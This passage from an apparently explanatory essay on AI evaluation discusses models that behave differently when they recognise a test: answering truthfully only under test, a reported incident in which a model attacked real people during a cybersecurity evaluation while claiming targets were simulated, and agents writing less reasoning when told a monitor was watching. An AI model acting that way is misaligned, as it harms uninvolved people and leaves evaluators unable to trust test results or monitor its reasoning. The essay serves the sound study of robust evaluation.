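The discount could be large. Suppose a model gives the true answer whenever it recognises a test and otherwise gives the answer people believe. If it recognises 96 per cent of test questions and makes no other mistakes, it will get 48 of the 50 crucial questions right, as many as the truthful model with 4 per cent random errors. In use, it would get no questions like these right. The questions that make the best tests may also be the easiest to recognise, because invented software libraries and century-old mistakes about chess are odd things to ask about.

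Bad results remain more informative than good ones when a model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. The same should hold for elicitation. If a model repeats a human mistake in a test when it demonstrably knows better, the failure should count even if the model suspects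 it is being tested.

Researchers could make tests harder to recognise by mixing the crucial questions into ordinary work, such as by adding a few programs with planted flaws to the bank's normal queue. They could also ask the same questions in settings that look more and less like tests and compare the answers. If the answers don't change, a pass is stronger evidence. Reading the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is becoming less dependable. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

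Most elicitation experiments used base models, while these measurements of test awareness come from finished assistants, so test awareness may have had little effect on the published results. It will matter more when researchers try the methods on the strongest models that have already had other training, which is where they most need to know whether the methods work.
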